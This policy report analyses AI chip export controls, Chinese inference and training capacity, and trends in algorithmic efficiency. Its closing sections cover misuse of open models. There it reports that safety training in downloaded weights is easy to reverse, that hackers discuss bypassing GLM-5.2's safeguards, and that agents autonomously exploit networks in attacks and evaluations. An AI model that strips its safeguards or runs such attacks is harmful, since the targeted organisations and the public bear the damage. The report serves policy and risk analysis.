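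The bottom row is also too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new text, but DeepSeek finds most of its users' input already in its cache. If 97% of a 128,000-token prompt were already cached, the chips would spend little time reading, and their output would be limited by how fast they could fetch each user's cache while writing. By Epoch AI's formula and efficiency factors, that limit is about 2 billion tokens per second, four times the figure in the table.

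With 8,000-token prompts, memory bandwidth limits a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs until it serves about 870 users at once, after which arithmetic speed is the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, the switch happens at about 130 users. A busy service therefore does use the arithmetic performance that export rules measure, and it takes fewer users to reach that point when prompts are long and new.

### China's chips

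China runs inference on older NVIDIA chips that its companies bought legally, smuggled NVIDIA chips, and whatever Huawei and smaller Chinese designers can supply.

Huawei has sold more chips than observers expected. In early 2025, Somala reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 300,000 of the older 910B that year. According to estimates in Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), it had sold a total of 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B by the end of March 2026.

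Analysts compare chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure leaves out memory, so it understates the performance of a chip like the H20 at generating answers. Epoch AI rates a 910C at 0.76 and a B200 at about 2.5. At that rate, all the 910Cs sold by March 2026 come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8.5 million for the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's token estimate.

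The Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs and work out how much heat they could remove. From this, they estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

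Horinger would still have a large capacity for inference. If a 910C reaches 60% of an H100's inference performance, the figure Somala gives for DeepSeek's tuned software, the campus could support 1.7 to 7.6 million of the agents described above. That range assumes the whole campus runs inference on a model of R1's size, but Huawei's documents suggest that it also does training.

New supply is the harder problem for China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that NVIDIA will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's full report projects that NVIDIA's lead in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte will widen from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold.

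In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its Ascend AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plan to train on them, TechNode (2026) reported in September, citing Bloomberg.

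### The Ascend 950 in live service

In 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that Western chips still produced most of DeepSeek's tokens. That had begun to change by 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released the code that runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

DeepSeek also published two hours of operating data. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reported that a card reading input at full load processed 26,030 new tokens per second, or 929,600 including repeated input, which made up 97.2% of the total.

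That is about six and a half times as much new text per chip as the H800s read in early 2025. Most of the gain comes from the model, since V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion weights per token it reads, compared with 37 billion for R1. The chip and the software together account for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

The same release compared the Ascend 950DT with a rival chip that DeepSeek did not name. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, inferred from technical details in the code that it was probably NVIDIA's B200 or GB200.

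| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of the rival chip |
|---|---|
| Speed for a single user | 94% |
| Total output, writing answers | 42% |
| Total input, reading prompts | 33% |
| Revenue per card-hour | 37% |

The first three figures come from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), and the last is 117.9 yuan against 318.1. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that the Ascend is 7% behind with 8 users and 64% behind with 256. One person would hardly notice the difference, but a company with millions of customers needs nearly three times as many Ascends as it would of the other chip.

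As 大G看科技 points out, a two-hour sample from one type of machine running one model is weak evidence. The revenue figures also assume 80% load and off-peak prices, and DeepSeek chose what to publish. But the software is open, so others can check the speeds, and DeepSeek's own figures show a gap of about three to one that is unfavorable to Huawei.

DeepSeek's agent traffic is a rough guide to how much use such chips can support. On 5 November, its agent software, DeepSeek Harness, had 1.54 million daily users and used 92 trillion tokens a day, according to a headline listed by 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). That is about 60 million tokens a day per user, more than twice the allowance for an agent in the estimates above. If all of it were V4.1 Flash traffic with the same share of repeated input, about 1,400 Ascend 950DTs at 80% load could process the input tokens. Even if generating the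 output took several times as many, the service would need fewer than 10,000 cards, a small part of the 160,000 that DeepSeek wants.

### Whether chip controls limit inference

Somala argued in 2025 that the controls limited training but had little effect on inference. He based this on the strengths of older chips and the efficiency of Chinese developers. He calculated that even with one-fifteenth of the hardware, a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would let China run nearly twice as much inference as the United States.

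The efficiency argument is the weakest part. It relies on a 27-fold difference in cost between R1 and OpenAI's o1, but that figure is the ratio of their prices, $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, and prices include profit. R1's price was about four times the 52 cents that DeepSeek's chips cost per million tokens. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on better chips.

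The Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view in an article that argues for keeping the controls. It expects China's chip shortage to get worse because demand for computing grows faster than Huawei can expand. By its estimate, three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. It also expects extra chips to let Chinese companies build data centres around the world that compete with American ones, so its argument concerns deployment as well as training.

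The arithmetic supports Somala's position on chat and the Council's on agents. A hundred million chat users need about 68,000 H20s, and China has many times that number. Ten million agents need between 200,000 and 2.2 million H20s, depending on how much of their input is repeated, and a bigger model would need more. Few people would notice the limit when using a chatbot, but they would notice rationed coding agents, higher prices, or a developer that offers its smaller model widely but restricts use of its larger one.

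OpenAI and Anthropic also ration use, even though they can buy any chip they like, so a shortage alone does not prove that the export controls are the cause. The controls change how many tokens a Chinese company gets from each chip and how many chips it can buy.

The cost per token of running an old chip can be low or very high, depending on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis has measured R1 on the H100 and the H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that these chips differ only in their memory.

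| Chip | Total tokens/s per chip at 50 tokens/s per user | Cost per million tokens at that speed | Highest tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | $4.38 | 1,376 |
| H200 | 982 | $0.34 | 2,965 |

In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek R1 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*), the H200 was about twice as productive as the H100 when users accepted slow answers, and 13 times as productive when each user got 50 tokens per second. Memory capacity probably explains much of the gap. R1 takes about 671 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than eight H100s can hold, so on H100s it has to run across two servers. The tests also used different software, which can matter as much as the chip. After DeepSeek V4's release, SemiAnalysis reported a hundredfold performance gain in 26 days (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*).

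An A100 has no more memory than an H100 and is slower in every respect, so it should do worse at either speed. A company that already owns A100s can more easily justify running them, because it pays only for power, space and staff. For new Ascends, the revenue figures set a rough ceiling on cost: a card that earns 37% as much as its NVIDIA rival is worthwhile only if it costs less than 37% as much per hour.

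Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, DeepSeek's 1,814 H800s would have drawn 2.7 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $5,200 a day, or 6% of the rental price. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, so an A100 needs between the same energy per token as an H100 and nearly twice as much. Doubling a cost that is only 6% of the rental price would not justify discarding a working chip.

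Power matters more for very large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the campus's computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. To match Colossus 2 with the chips at Horinger, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts. China may be able to supply this more easily than other countries could because its power supply is expanding fast, which is the advantage that *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes. More power can make up for inefficient chips, but Huawei would also need about 1.5 million 910Cs, more than it had sold by March.

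How long a stock of older chips lasts depends on which models its owner wants to run. If demand started at one million agents and grew tenfold a year, a million H20s would run out of capacity after 8 to 20 months. But the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so the same chips could come close to keeping up if users were content with today's quality. Users who want to run next year's best model all day at full length will need chips that China cannot yet make in large numbers.

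## Whether efficiency also loosens the limit on training

A company can only serve a model that somebody has trained, and older chips fall furthest behind in training. But the computing needed to train a model of a given quality keeps falling, so a lab with few good chips can train better models every year without buying more. Labs with more chips usually get the same savings, so it is less clear that the lab with fewer chips catches up.

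### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits training efficiency into the number of operations a dollar buys, which depends on hardware, and the performance a model gets from those operations, which depends on algorithms. Both improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

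Suppose one lab has 1,000 units of compute, another has 50, and better algorithms make every unit go ten times as far. A model that used to take 400 units now takes 40, so the small lab can train it for the first time. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. The large lab can now train a model that would have taken 10,000 units under the old methods, which nobody could do before. They call this the performance effect. The large lab still has 20 times as much compute, and the small lab still cannot match the large lab's old best model, which now takes 100 units.

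How far behind the small lab is in time depends on how fast both labs are moving:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the number of operations a lab can run, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a large lab has 20 times the compute of a small one. If algorithms improve tenfold a year for both and neither buys chips, the small lab reaches the large lab's starting level of effective compute after 1.3 years. If both also expand their hardware fivefold a year, it takes about nine months. This growth lets the small lab reach any given level sooner, but the large lab stays 20 times ahead.

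The formula assumes that the ratio stays the same. Pilz and colleagues note that in practice the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, and that both of these lengthen the lag. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But some leading developers publish their weights, which lets everyone else skip the training.

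### How fast training gets cheaper

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. After three years, a 3-fold annual fall cuts the requirement by a factor of 27, and a 60-fold annual fall cuts it by a factor of 216,000.

The lowest figures are for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction falls about 3-fold a year, and says the rate would be higher if it included later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study.

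Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted this relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

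The least certain input is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it produce large errors in the result. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold annual fall, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give a 20-fold fall. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

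The choice of models changes the answer in another way. If a developer reaches a new level of capability by using a lot of compute with ordinary training methods, the next model to match it will look very efficient by comparison. Ho and co-authors left out models they knew to be distilled, since their training compute does not include the compute used to train their teacher models. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and someone who wants to know how little compute a rival needs to catch up would include those models anyway.

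Most of the highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning the least compute anyone has since needed to match a level that some model had already reached. A developer catching up knows the level is achievable, can copy published methods, can train on the leader's answers and can tune its model to the tests. The leader has none of these advantages when it tries to reach a new level. Reasoning models lower the measured training compute further because they move part of the computation to inference. A rate of 20-fold or more may well be right for a lab repeating last year's results but much too high for a lab advancing the frontier.

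### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known case of efficient training is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. According to DeepSeek (2024), the final training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
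| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training V3 took 54 days on 2,048 chips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. This omission is large, since Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. The price is also notional, calculated as if the chips were rented. A lab that rented 2,048 chips for 54 days could not produce V3 unless it already knew how to design and train it.

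Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares V3's training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many GPU-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also about 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses, and the two developers trained on similar amounts of text. Mixture-of-experts, which other developers were already using, therefore accounts for nearly the whole difference. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, using standard formulas adjusted for mixture-of-experts to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3.

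Epoch AI calls V3 an ordinary example of algorithmic progress. That seems right about the methods, although an 11-fold saving over Llama 3.1, a model only five months older, is much faster progress than 3-fold a year. The saving is so large because Llama 3.1 took an unusually large amount of compute to train.

V3 is also weak evidence that old chips are good enough for training, because the H800 does the arithmetic that matters for AI as fast as an H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists two reductions from the H100, one in 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use, and one in the links between chips in a server, which run at 400 GB/s instead of 900. To work around the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers added eight fast network cards to each server, avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips during training, and scheduled data transfers to overlap with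 computation.

DeepSeek could not have worked around slow arithmetic so easily. The H20 has 15% of the H800's 8-bit speed, so V3's 2,048-chip training run would have taken about a year on H20s. A100s, which lack the FP8 format that V3 used, would have been about as slow. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), said the company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

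### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute can stay competitive. An efficiency technique narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps frontier labs, because an equal benefit leaves the gap at tenfold.

The poorer lab could invent better methods, as DeepSeek did with its compressed attention cache and its reinforcement-learning method. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to find savings, and a failed experiment wastes less compute on a small training run than on a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute, and the richer labs can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The article credits Google and OpenAI with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and its author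 thinks the richer labs are more likely to make the next big discovery.

Copying an advance is easier than discovering it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Yet a copier still has to find out which details matter and then train for perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed their need for research. Leaders copy too, and open models are the easiest to copy. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to work at the largest scales, so they would also help the labs DeepSeek was trying to catch.

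Distillation favours the follower more clearly. The author still doubts that the three methods together can fully make up for a tenfold shortage, though he does not rule it out.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the delay such a shortage causes. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 6-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold, and a steady tenfold gap produces a lag of about eight months. If algorithms improve 3-fold or 20-fold instead, the lag is ten months or six. On the better tests, open models also trail the leaders by six to ten months, and most of the best open models are Chinese. Some of the agreement may be luck, because nobody knows the exact compute gap, and the leaders' secrets lengthen the lag while the followers' distillation shortens it. But it suggests that compute alone could explain a lag of this size.

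By the same formula, a tighter limit lengthens the lag only slightly. Widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds just two or three months, because the lag grows with the logarithm of the gap.

In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the gap between American and Chinese labs not to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. It also noted that the leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. That would widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

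### Gains that need scale

The example so far has given both labs the same tenfold gain, but some improvements help large training runs much more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements to measure how much compute each saved. At this small scale, the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than 10-fold in total, and they estimated that the ones they had not tested would contribute less than another 10-fold.

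They found that most of the missing gain came from the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading training runs in 2017, the saving was about 77-fold. They estimate that this switch and a better rule for balancing model size against training text account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

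If an efficiency improvement gives the large lab a tenfold gain and the small lab a threefold one, the large lab's lead grows from 20-fold to 67-fold, even though the small lab can train better models than before.

The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than those in use, so the 77-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The results are also more relevant to hobbyists than to companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which already train at scales where the transformer's advantages appear. The more important question for these companies is whether the next big improvement will appear only in training runs too large for them.

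Josephson thinks it probably will, and concludes that export controls slow progress by making such discoveries harder to find and test. In his team's tests on a 165-million-parameter model, three improvements that work at any scale together saved 3.5-fold in compute, while he credits the transformer with saving 10- to 50-fold at large scale. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can run the largest experiments. Josephson replies that "small" at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. His reply answers the objection well for university researchers, but less well for Chinese companies, which can still rent about 750 H100s abroad without a licence.

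### Whether small models converge

A different argument holds that the leader's advantage shrinks even if its lead in compute keeps growing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, its error in predicting text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in operations, and 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute is used. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the error above 1.7 by about 30%, so each increase lowers the error by less than the one before.

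They then compare two developers who start with $1,000 each. Better hardware and algorithms raise what a dollar buys by about 3.9-fold a year for both. The first developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the second raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the second developer has over 300,000 times as much compute as the first, and to 0.01 after twenty.

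The result is correct for loss, but users pay for what a model can do. The paper points out that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model can be much worse at arithmetic and have nearly the same average loss. According to the paper, the result also may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, which no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from such training. The paper's own comparison of real models was inconclusive when it used parameter counts as a stand-in for training compute.

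*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that whether the gap between the two developers closes depends on the measure. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score out of 100 does, the gap eventually closes. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly.

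The gap between two models can close on one kind of measure and persist on the other. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and another on 0.1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. But the longest task each can finish about half the time is 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second. If the error rates keep falling while the second model stays ten times as reliable, their scores on short tasks will converge near 100%, but the second will still handle tasks ten times as long. Both outcomes have occurred in chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion but a large computer still beats the phone.

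Pilz and colleagues had made a similar distinction. Followers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy two decades ago. In direct competition, such as trading or litigation, even a slight advantage may be worth a lot to the leader.

The evidence on current models fits the unbounded case better. On Ho and co-authors' scale, capability rises with the logarithm of compute and has no maximum, so a constant ratio of compute gives a constant gap in capability. Agents have also made long tasks more valuable. Convergence describes progress on a fixed task well, such as answering graduate-level science questions, once the frontier has moved past it, but it is a poor way to predict who will have the best software agent in 2030.

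### What happens to a compute limit over time

Some governments use a fixed number of training operations to decide which models need oversight. Gundlach and colleagues give the threshold as 10^25 for the European Union and 10^26 for the United States. Other limits also amount to a fixed number of operations. A Chinese company that rents just under the November threshold can perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in six months, and one RTX 5090 running for a year at a third of its peak speed can perform about 4 × 10^21. The table shows how many years a capability would take to come within reach of each, at three rates of progress.

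| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^27 to 4 × 10^24 (rented chips) | From 10^27 to 4 × 10^21 (one gaming card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 3 years |

The last column is the least reliable because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. Also, if many gains appear only at scale, the compute needed will fall more slowly for small runs. The middle column is more worrying for anyone relying on the remote-access rule to keep today's capabilities out of reach.

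Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, bases an argument on this decay. He considers what would happen if governments decided that advanced AI had become too dangerous and agreed to ban training runs above some amount of compute. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. He prefers limiting training to limiting the use of trained models because training is much easier to monitor. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but a few GPUs can run it, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

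Better algorithms weaken such a ban. Developers could train a dangerous model within the permitted amount of compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Developers could also train it on too few chips for anyone to monitor. At some point, perhaps when one consumer GPU is enough to train such a model, the ban would stop working. Barnett therefore thinks that a pause of more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research. He regards algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows in advance when it will have gone too far. He recommends acting early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor what chips are doing.

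His argument does not depend on the 60-fold rate. The slower rates for new capabilities are a better guide to his ban, because nobody would have trained the forbidden model, so nobody could copy its methods or distil its answers. Those rates would give governments years rather than months. The faster rates apply to export controls, because the American models that Chinese developers want to match already exist.

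A limit on relative position does not weaken in the same way. If controls hold China to a twentieth of America's training compute, it stays at a twentieth when both countries adopt the same better algorithms. Under limits on individual chips, a buyer falls further behind even as the best model it can train improves. The 21,000 TPP ceiling for case-by-case licences is 15% of a Rubin GPU's rating, and that share will fall as NVIDIA's chips get faster.

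Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls act as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling for abilities with a maximum, but can create a lasting gap in other abilities. That gap lasts only if the ratio of compute holds, which depends on how many chips Huawei and its suppliers can make and how many foreign chips China can still buy, rent or smuggle.

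## Which harms need one running copy and which need many

Officials have given several reasons for limiting computing power. The October 2022 chip controls aimed to slow China's military modernisation, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cited cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026). These harms require very different amounts of inference. One running copy of a model may be enough to help somebody break into a hospital's network, but automating a large research programme takes thousands of chips. A chip limit directly restricts the research programme by limiting how many copies can run, but it affects the hacker only by delaying when somebody trains and publishes a good enough model.

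### Attacks with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software written for authorised security testing. The NCSC said they combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

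The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new kind of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, so its statement doesn't show how many attacks depended on each.

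The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents, some of which run older open models such as DeepSeek's. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness.

Attackers have also used closed models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the US think tank IAPS, notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of one operation. They needed no AI chips of their own because Anthropic ran the model.

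Open models only recently became good enough to be worth an attacker's money. In August 2026, Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which builds AI hacking tools for security testing, told CyberScoop that open and mid-priced models had crossed a threshold and now gave net value at a lower price. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 supports this. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and was built with a path to the goal, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

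### Why downloaded weights lose their safeguards

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. These protections depend on the model running on computers the company controls. Someone who downloads a model's weights runs the model elsewhere, so the protections don't apply, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

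The remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can alter it. AISI describes the training as often easy to reverse.

Some open models have had weak safeguards from the start. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, and that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Hackers in Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

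### Biology

Help with a dangerous biological protocol also takes little computing. A hundred answers of 20,000 tokens each come to 2 million tokens, which an RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model would generate in about ten hours.

It is much less clear how useful the answers would be. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training the larger one further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. According to the model card, the resulting model still fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already performed nearly as well. That was reassuring about the release, but open models have improved a great deal since then.

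Knowledge tests can also mislead. Gupta and Reddie point out that WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge, measures whether a model can answer questions about dangerous materials, but not whether it could guide somebody through making them.

Some of the risk comes from models other than chatbots. Researchers showed that an AI system built for drug discovery could generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many not on regulators' watchlists. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that specialised models of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could aid weapon development while needing little compute to train.

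### An open model at the level of Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected open-source and Chinese developers to replicate those skills within 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026). People then argued about how dangerous an open model with those skills would be.

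Lambert thought the alarm was overdone. In Interconnects, he guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters, so running it would take something like 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day. Far more people could download such a model than could run it. He stressed that the numbers were rough, but the memory formula supports the chip count, since 8 trillion parameters at 8 bits exactly fill the memory of 100 H100s.

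That argument is convincing for a bored teenager but weak for organised crime or a government. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits would halve the number of chips needed. Under the November remote-access rule, a Chinese company can still rent, without a licence, about seven times as many H100s as Lambert's estimate. An attacker can also pay a hosting company by the token, although the company can monitor what its customers do.

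Kimi K3, a smaller model, completed the simulated network attack only about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. K3 is about a third the size of Lambert's guess for Mythos. At 4 bits, it fits on three eight-chip H100 servers, which would cost about $1,150 a day at $2 per chip-hour. Mythos still did better, finishing three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps, while K3 averaged 17.

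How close an open model comes to the frontier depends on how narrow the skill is. Lambert expected open models to stay fairly close in coding, because developers can train on public code, while law and medicine offer less to learn from. He thought most hacking ability might follow from coding ability, but wasn't sure how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos.

The tests partly support his view, since the lag AISI measured was shorter on short cyber tasks than on long attacks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reads this in *Import AI 465* as a sign that open models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. SC Media UK makes a similar point about GLM-5.2, arguing that a model that is good at spotting flaws may still fail to confirm them, write a reliable exploit or move through the stages of a real attack. K3's failure to produce a full exploit in the joint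 tests fits that description.

An attacker can make up for some of this with software that plans the steps and keeps track of what has failed. IAPS notes that smaller models from as early as late 2024 completed other simulated attacks when researchers gave them such software. Lawfare reports that security researchers are also getting better at finding bugs with open models. A narrow skill and good software may therefore be enough to attack a badly defended target.

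Lambert returned to the question at the end of October, after a wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise with this wave, and he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

### What extra compute gives a single attacker

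Compute still matters to someone attacking a single target. IAPS reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in AISI's simulated attacks.

Such a run is cheap. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker using their own hardware is limited by time instead. If the model writes one token for every 25 it reads, as coding agents do, it writes nearly 4 million tokens per run. Writing them would take V4 Flash about two days on a gaming card with offloading, not counting the time to read new text. A hundred runs would take half a year on one card, or two days on a hundred cards.

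Repeated attempts can partly replace a better model:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n is the number of attempts. At K3's rate of one in ten, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The best closed model in the same tests finished 7 of 10 attempts, so it would need only two. The estimate for K3 is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Real defenders may also notice the first few failures. If a model lacks a skill the attack requires, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

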